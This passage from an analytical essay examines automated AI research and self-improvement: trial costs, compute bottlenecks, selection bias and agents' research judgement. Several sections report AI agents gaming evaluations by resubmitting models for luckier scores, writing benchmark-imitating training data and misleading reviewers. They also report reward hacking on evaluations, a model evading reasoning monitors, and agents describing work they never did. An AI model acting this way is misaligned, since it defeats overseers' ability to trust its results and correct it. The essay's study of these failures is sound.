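| Success-story algorithm with a self-changing learner | Instruction probabilities, including those for self-change | Instructions, rewards, keeping rule | Blind at first, then shaped by earlier changes | Unclear, since the tasks were arranged to help |
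| Gödel machine | Any of its software | Whatever it can't prove worth changing | Search for proofs | Unknown, as a theoretical design |
| OOPS | Stored programs, probabilities of later instructions | Instructions, order of tasks, division of time | Blind draws, weighted by past solutions | Yes, about a thousandfold in one calculated case |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | Language model, scoring tasks | Language model | Improvers got better with GPT-4, worse with weaker models |
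| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code, tools and prompts | Language models, benchmark, archive, sampling rule | Language models that read records of failures | More changes worked, but each trial used more money |
| FreeEvolve | The agent and the way of running experiments | Language model, test environments | Language model that reviews past results | The process improved with experience |
| A-Evolve-Training | Trained model, training methods, search plan | Starting software, top-level rules, competition score | Agents that explore assigned ideas | No, gains went from 0.02 to 0.01 a round |

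The clearest speed-ups came in the small, older systems, where tasks shared simple patterns and an earlier solution could make a later one thousands of times more likely. The language-model systems solve far more useful problems, but their changes come from models that already have extensive programming knowledge. Those models usually stay the same.

A direct test of acceleration in the Darwin Gödel Machine would be fairly simple. Researchers could have one agent from early in the search and one from late each improve fresh copies of the same starting agent, with the same language model and budget. If the later agent reached a given score with less money, it would be better at making improvements. The run in which the first agent made every change is close to half of this test, but nobody has tried the late agent on the same starting point.

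## What a trial costs, when it misleads, and who picks the next one

The average cost of an improvement is the cost of one trial divided by the hit rate. If one trial in a million succeeds, each improvement costs about $10,000 when a trial costs one cent, and $100 million when a trial costs $100. Blind search is therefore affordable only when trials are very cheap, and the cost of a trial in AI varies enormously.

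### From packing circles to training a frontier model

Mathematical puzzles are among the cheapest problems to run trials on. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that repeatedly rewrote its own program for packing 27 circles into a square. The resulting packing beat a 2011 record by 0.023 percent, and a separate program can check it in a fraction of a second. When a language model writes the candidate programs, writing them can cost more than checking them. Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling cost about one cent per program.

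A perturbed model takes longer to test because it has to answer questions. In Gan and Isola's search on 200 chips, each trial took one chip about 19 seconds. Training takes longer still. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods for models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method got about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.

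At the expensive end, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on over 100,000 chips, according to Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*.

| Candidate | Approximate cost of one trial | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of circles | A fraction of a second to check | Cognizant |
| Short program from a language model | 1 cent | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Perturbed language model | 19 seconds on one chip | Gan and Isola |
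| Small model with a new training method | 30 minutes on one chip | Chen and colleagues |
| Coding agent with a change to its own code | $275 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Frontier model trained from scratch | Over 100,000 chips for the whole run | Zeeb |

One day on 100,000 chips is 2.4 million chip-hours. Ignoring differences between the chips, that is enough for 4.8 million of the half-hour training trials or about 450 million perturbed models. Full training runs take too much compute for anyone to search over them blindly, whatever the hit rate.

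The agents' own time costs much less than people's. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of its language model and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project in which 800 hours of agent research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training.

### Testing on small models first

Researchers avoid most full-sized trials by testing ideas on small models first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ideas would help a large model. Trying all 1,000 at full size would take about 100 training runs per success. Now suppose a small test passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the bad ones. That leaves about 8 good ideas and 50 bad ones to try at full size, or about seven full runs per success.

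A gain on a small model may vanish on a large one. Suppose a standard design's error falls by 10 percent each time computation rises tenfold. A new design starts with 3 percent less error, but its error falls by only 8 percent per tenfold increase. After two such increases, the standard design's error is 81 percent of its starting level, while the new design's is 82 percent of that same level. The new design is now slightly worse, and it will fall further behind as the models grow.

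Small tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that only help at larger scales. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, so the Transformer would have looked like a minor improvement in a small enough test. Testing at several sizes shows whether an advantage is growing or shrinking, but researchers still have to extrapolate to sizes that nobody has tried.

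Chen and colleagues found that the gains from the methods their agents had discovered held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but the gap between a 2-billion-weight model and a frontier one is much larger. They didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Whether computing power would limit acceleration

If AI systems become able to do most AI research, progress might accelerate even with a fixed number of chips, because better software would make these AI researchers more capable, and they could then improve the software further. People who expect this call it a software-only intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers also need chips to run experiments, and thinking faster wouldn't give them more chips.

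Economists describe the disagreement with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. In a standard formula, research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power for experiments. Let both start at 1. The table shows what happens to output if labour increases and computing power stays the same.

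| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, a shortage of computing power puts a ceiling on output, however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power substitute for each other easily, so computing power need not prevent acceleration. In their second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about 0. Neither estimate is conclusive, because they had limited data, particularly on wages and on the computing power used for research.

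The two answers differ because they count different things as an experiment. If small experiments reliably predict what will work on large models, a clever researcher can learn a lot from a fixed number of chips. If only experiments at the frontier are informative, each experiment takes more compute with every generation of models, so the same chips can run fewer of them. In the waiting-time model, this lowers *s*, possibly below 1.

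Later work has described the problem but not resolved it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five possible bottlenecks: human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for running AI researchers, computing power for training, and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour. It explicitly leaves out limits from experiments and training but includes a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of research effort, for example, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

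A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives some evidence that σ is above 0. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. That trade would make no sense if σ were 0 and chips were the scarce input. But the question was hypothetical and covered only a modest trade under present conditions. σ could still be well below 1, in which case computing power would soon limit the gains from a hundredfold increase in AI labour.

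The debate hardly matters for a purely blind search. More thinking doesn't improve its candidates, so it can go faster only by running more trials or using less computing power on each one. A shortage of computing power hurts it more than it hurts any other method.

### The best of fifty identical designs

Cheap trials have a drawback of their own, because running many of them makes it likelier that the winner was just lucky. Suppose a researcher tests 50 designs on 100 yes-or-no questions each, and every design has a true accuracy of 50 percent. The standard deviation of a score is

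√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the middle, so the best design will score about 61 percent. It looks 11 points better than chance, though all the designs are identical. With 5,000 designs, the best would score about 68 percent.

The remedy is to retest the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. On 100 fresh questions, it would score 50 percent on average. Gideoni and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they retested their agent scaffolds. But if a researcher tries one winner after another on the same second test until one does well, that test has become part of the selection and its questions are no longer fresh.

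Luck also matters when some designs really are better than others. Suppose the designs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the researcher can collect 5,000 answers in total, either spread over many designs or concentrated on a few.

| Designs | Questions for each | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 12.1 points | 1.7 points |
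| 10 | 500 | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |

Trying 50 designs gives the most impressive result but the smallest real improvement. The loss is worse in a cumulative search because the next candidates build on the winner.

Agents can learn to exploit this kind of luck. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 of their agents' attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

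### Searches that find flaws in the test

Fresh questions don't help if the test is faulty, because a candidate that exploits a fault on the old questions can exploit it again on the new ones. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug that awards full marks. A search of 100 candidates has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while a search of a million is almost certain to. That candidate then scores higher than every candidate that didn't trigger the bug. A more powerful search therefore needs a better evaluator, even if nothing in the search is trying to cheat.

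A directed search can find such flaws much sooner, because a language model can work out how a test probably operates. Exploiting these flaws is called reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* cites TechCrunch's report on tests in 25 scenarios by the startup Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the evaluation 0.8 percent of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. A rate of 0.8 percent is reassuring for a few trials, but 1,000 independent trials would still produce about eight false successes, and selection favours those results.

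Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from their agents and had a separate program do the scoring. The total score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. Another model read each method's code before it could run. Ten of the 39 cheating attempts involved training data that imitated the benchmarks, and eight involved misleading the reviewer; some did both. None of these reached the top three. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

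Reading the agents' reasoning may become a less reliable safeguard. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. The agents' output is also hard to read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organization Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. When told to raise a score, agents sometimes cheated openly, and nobody could easily predict when they would.

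A test can also mislead without anyone exploiting it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by Epoch AI in which changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. A search that tunes a model to one set-up could gain several points that disappear in another.

### Agents that can test their ideas

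Choosing trials better means running fewer of them, which lowers the cost and leaves fewer chances for a lucky result. The strongest evidence that AI agents can direct research usefully comes from Chen and colleagues' main experiment. They chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read a survey of the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared the results.

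The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and reduced the failures in most of the simulated conversations used as a final test. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the people closed 20 percent.

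The agents had a large advantage because they could test and revise their ideas and the people couldn't. Each agent score is also the best of about 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. At a steady rate of 150 methods in 48 hours, the agents would have tried about 20 methods before beating the best of roughly four human ideas. So the experiment shows that agents with feedback beat people without it, but not that an agent's first idea is better than a person's.

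The study also doesn't show how much better than chance the agents chose their methods, because no version of the system picked methods at random. Knowledge may have helped. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap that the agents closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though each figure comes from a single run. But the agents tried a narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach close to that of a well-known earlier paper. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the results.

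In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65 percent on a test of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training. An AI system can therefore improve a more capable one, at least when people have defined the failures and built the test.

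### Choosing between proposals without a test

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), studied the choice between research proposals separately from carrying them out. They asked ten safety researchers to score proposals that a Claude model had written, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one proposal, then asked 19 AI models to predict the preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human experts. The other 18 models' scores were within the range that chance would explain.

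Even the 60 percent could be luck. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the best of 19 such models would score just under 60 percent on average. But Fable 5 may have some skill, since its score rose from 48 percent with brief reasoning to 60 percent with long reasoning. It was also the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

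Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question from the models, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

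Human judgement isn't a very reliable standard either. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before their discussions, and the 77 percent applies only to pairs that confident researchers had scored far apart. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and argued that neither people nor models could give a considered opinion under those conditions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the preferred ones may not have been better.

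Models seem to do better when the decision is smaller and they have more evidence. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic measurement, based on real research sessions, in which the model proposed the next step. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal beat the human researcher's in 50 percent of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60 percent. Choosing a next step draws on all the results so far, while choosing a project means predicting results that don't exist yet.

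### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the complete process with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its language model, chips for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

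The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, close to those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small, handmade or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach again. Other AI tools repeatedly reviewed the work and found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

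The agents didn't fail for lack of resources. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, and that one declared its project finished seven hours early. When their review tools disagreed, the agents relied too much on the most lenient one. An agent can't know what more trials would be worth if it can't tell whether its work is good enough.

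Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model.

Tests with newer models support the same conclusion. Inc. Russia reports a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open problems from physics, chemistry and related fields. None of the resulting 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and about 114 failed checks of scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers free of such violations. It also judged the papers, which is a reason for caution, although human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality about two-thirds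 of the time.

Working longer didn't lead to better papers, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 1.3 hours.

### Why a score makes such a difference

An agent with a reliable score can succeed even if most of its ideas fail. It can try 150 methods and use the score to pick the best one, and the failures waste only computing time. Without a score, it has to rely on its own judgement to tell good ideas from bad.

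A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and an agent picks the best-looking of 150. With a perfect score, the idea it picks is on average about 2.6 standard deviations better than a typical one. If it has only its own impressions, and these follow a bell curve too, then impressions that rank two ideas correctly 77 percent of the time have a correlation of 0.75 with true quality. The pick is then about 2.0 standard deviations better than typical. At 60 percent, the correlation is 0.31 and the advantage falls to 0.8. At 50 percent, having 150 ideas is no better than having one. (The calculation flatters both people and models, because *TASTE* used pairs with an unusually clear winner.)

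More agents don't necessarily make up for poor judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that research agents share weights, training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If ten reviewers each miss a flaw 30 percent of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million if they are independent, but still 30 percent if they are copies that reason identically. Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety research in particular, where unnoticed errors could add up to a false assurance that a dangerous system is safe.

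### What better and faster agents could change

Agents' judgement may improve. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 percent of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

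Developers could also train judgement directly. AI Research Brief's *700K Paper Pairs Distill Taste, Null Spaces Expose Blind Spots* (2026) describes a model trained on 700,000 pairs of papers to recognise which kind gets more citations. The model outperformed GPT-5.2 as a judge. Citations partly measure fashion, so such a model might steer research towards popular topics. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past experiments instead, to predict which new ones are worth running. That would give the agent an imperfect score that takes little compute, where it now has none.

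Training time limits how much faster agents would help. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five agents worked for 48 hours on 150 methods, or about 1.6 agent-hours per method. Training took about half an hour of that, so even an agent that thought instantly could have run only about three times as many trials on the same chips. Faster thinking helps even less when experiments are longer, and Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial takes three days, thinking a hundred times faster saves only an hour or so per trial. Picking the right experiment twice as often would halve the wait.
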